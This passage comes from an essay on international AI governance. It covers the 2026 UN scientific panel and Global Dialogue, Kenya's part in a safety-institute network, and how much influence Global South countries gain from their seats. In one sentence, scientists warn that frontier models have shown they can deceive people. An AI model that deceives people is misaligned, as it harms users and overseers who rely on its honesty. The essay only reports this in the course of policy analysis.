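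The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the panel's members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American diplomats considered the panel an overreach by the UN. Each African and Latin American government has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies. These governments could therefore help create a panel that the United States didn't want, but they could not make its companies show the panel anything.

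Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Orembo, a member of the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, described it in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). The organisers had framed the session on safety around making national rules compatible, which skipped the question of what the rules should protect people from. Scientists warned that frontier models had shown they could deceive people, and a middle group of countries wanted common standards. Most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity instead. Pakistan's delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that when a few places have most of the AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about AI's risks.

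The scientific panel presented a preliminary report at the meeting. It found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, partly because its countries depend on foreign technology. The report also cited a machine translation of "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an example of a danger that tests of frontier models rarely cover.

Orembo calls the Dialogue successful but limited by its many competing agendas, and describes arguments but no decisions. The Dialogue produced no known binding commitments. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

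### Does a seat give these countries influence?

People who want African and Latin American governments in these bodies argue that absent countries have to accept whatever the others decide. Kenya's membership of the network of institutes offers some support for this. In 2025 the network's members tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The other members had little reason to choose Kiswahili, so it probably would not have been tested without Kenya. This is a small result, but developers could use the findings to fix their models.

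Orembo replies that a seat isn't enough. Kenya has joined the network and created a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under supervision, but it still lacks the technical capacity to test an imported frontier model by itself. Even institutes with that capacity often depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. A delegate without test results can ask for African languages on the list and object to a definition, but has to rely on other countries' claims about what a model can do.

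Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different kinds of decision. Poorer countries can influence which problems an international body studies, and the UN panel's attention to mistranslated medicines suggests that they may already be doing so. They have much less influence over how companies train and release models. For example, Kenya's delegate can help get Kiswahili into a test but can't delay the release of a model that fails it.

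This is a problem for advocates who hoped to use these bodies to spread concern about catastrophic risk. The more say poorer countries have, the more time meetings are likely to spend on welfare systems that refuse people without appeal, or on medical advice in languages that developers never tested. Orembo accepts that deception and biological weapons deserve serious attention, but thinks ordinary failures already threaten far more people in countries with weak courts and regulators. Advocates who dismiss this as a distraction will probably lose their audience's support. If they help a ministry learn to test medical translation, the people they train could later test for more serious dangers, although the two kinds of testing need partly different skills.

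Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, so that countries can share the few specialists they have. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* also proposes an African institute. A shared institute makes more sense than 55 small ones, but it would need years of funding. If that came from the foreign governments and companies that already pay for most of Kenya's AI research, they would have a say in what the institute tested.
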